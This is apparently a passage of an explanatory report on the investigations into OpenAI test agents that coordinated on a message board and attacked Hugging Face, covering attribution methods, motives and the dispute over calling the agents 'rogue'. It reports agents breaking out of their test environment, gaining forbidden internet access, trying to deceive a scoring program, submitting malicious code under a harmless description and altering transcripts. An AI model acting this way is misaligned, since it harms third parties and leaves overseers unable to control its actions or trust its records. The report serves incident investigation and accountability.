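To find out which agent had done what, the investigators had to match the messages on the board to the runs that wrote them. They worked mainly from a copy of the board and the agents' transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The board contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from less than two weeks.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether anything was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the writer of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and found the writers of a quarter. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the transcripts, even though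 they already gave a detailed account.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, using a simpler rule. It included the runs of either model during the incident whose transcripts mentioned the message board. The investigators repeated the test with another 100 random messages:

- For 93, they found the exact action that wrote the message.
- For 6 more, they found the agent but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing.
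- For 1, they found no writer.

METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. It estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of that activity, because some ended early and others lost material when OpenAI's system reset an agent's environment. The sample had one failure in 100, so a true failure rate of up to about 5% is still plausible. That result supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%".

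The test also provides evidence about whether other models were involved. The larger set of transcripts contained only the internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, so reading it couldn't have revealed a third model. But if a third model had written a large share of the messages, many of the 100 would have had no writer in the set. Other models therefore probably wrote no more than about 5% of the messages. An agent could still have attacked Hugging Face without posting anything.

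### Names that misled the investigators

The agents chose their own names on the board, and METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. One agent's name included "PHASEONE", taken from the program that the agent was supposed to break into. The word appeared in many messages, and METR's investigators mistook it for a stage of a joint project.

Two important agents had names beginning with PHASEONE because OpenAI had given them the same task. The first started the main message board. The second arrived about ten hours later with a much larger budget, received the first one's notes, and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Investigators would have missed one of the main organisers if they took PHASEONE for a stage of a plan, or merged two agents if they took it for one.

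The names were also easy to misuse. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 of them had signed 429 messages by the end of the day. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the message, but the investigators needed the transcripts to link a key to a particular run. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they concluded that a name usually did refer to one agent.

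One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending, because a reset had erased its recent history. If an investigator had asked whether it wrote them, it could have sincerely but wrongly denied it.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face, the victim, and METR, which investigated the intrusion, reached different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had said much the same on 21 July. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

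Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other attempts that would show how the scoring worked.

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. Scoring was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate. Both motives would lead an agent to search for the same private datasets, so Hugging Face could hardly have told the motives apart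 using only its own logs.

The agents were also mistaken, because OpenAI was not checking transcripts in this way. They could have submitted the flags and passed. An investigator using inverse planning with the true rules of the test would have predicted this, and would have found the attack on Hugging Face pointless. To predict an agent's actions, the investigator has to consider the agent's beliefs, including false ones.

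So many instances behaved alike partly because they had a common reason to cheat. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, so even agents working separately had reason to look for a way to cheat. They could then work together through the board, so the 700 attackers were not independent cases, though they had not set out as a group to attack Hugging Face.

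### How far to trust the investigations

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI handled its own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also says that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made judgement calls.

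The investigators could not question or rerun the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, since the model had broken out of its test environment, but it prevented the most direct test of whether the model would do so again.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, and those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The analysis agents made serious mistakes: one left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to protect other agents,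 but doubts that it would have detected such lies.

These problems affect the account of the agents' motives more than the split between the models, because identifying motives requires interpreting the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators already knew which model had produced each transcript. METR estimates that agents had also altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says the attempts it observed never affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

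The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI supplied the data for both and drew on METR's work in writing its own. The best independent evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is still the match with Hugging Face's records.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Some critics object to calling these agents "rogue" at all. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that the word makes a company's failures look like the independent choices of a machine. They point to decisions that people at OpenAI made over 64 days:

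- On 26 May a team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but did not shut the work down.
- On 27 June staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its security tests, two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory.
- After confirming on 20 July that its models were involved, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the research models and found one more version running on 29 July.

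Nguyen and colleagues think investigators should start with these decisions, because starting with the model's behaviour may help the company build its defence. Their timeline misleadingly lists the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June. Those figures belong to a board that agents started on 8 July, after OpenAI had wiped the earlier one. The staff who let the test continue in June had not ignored a board of that size, though they had seen agents doing something they were not supposed to do.

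OpenAI gives more weight to the models. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem. By September, OpenAI had concluded that the models were resorting to *misaligned* strategies (ones their developer did not intend) to solve hard tasks.

There is good reason to study the models' behaviour. OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. Fixing only the server would have left the cause of that behaviour in place.

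But OpenAI was also responsible for much of that behaviour. Its own review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task when run with the software and instructions the company gives customers. The choice of test conditions therefore mattered a great deal, as Nguyen and colleagues argue.

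An agent can be rogue, in the sense of doing harm its operator did not authorise, even if the operator was also negligent. Identifying the models that carried out the attack does not settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. Investigators can answer that only by examining what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

In September, OpenAI still described the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind by its models and the internal research model as the main cause. In November, Nguyen and colleagues reported that outside researchers and companies had since disclosed at least a dozen other security incidents involving OpenAI. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries into the Hugging Face case. Nearly all public information about it still came from OpenAI's report and conference talk, METR's report and Hugging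 Face's account. Only Hugging Face's account began with evidence that OpenAI had not supplied, so the inquiries could add a good deal if investigators obtain OpenAI's internal records directly.
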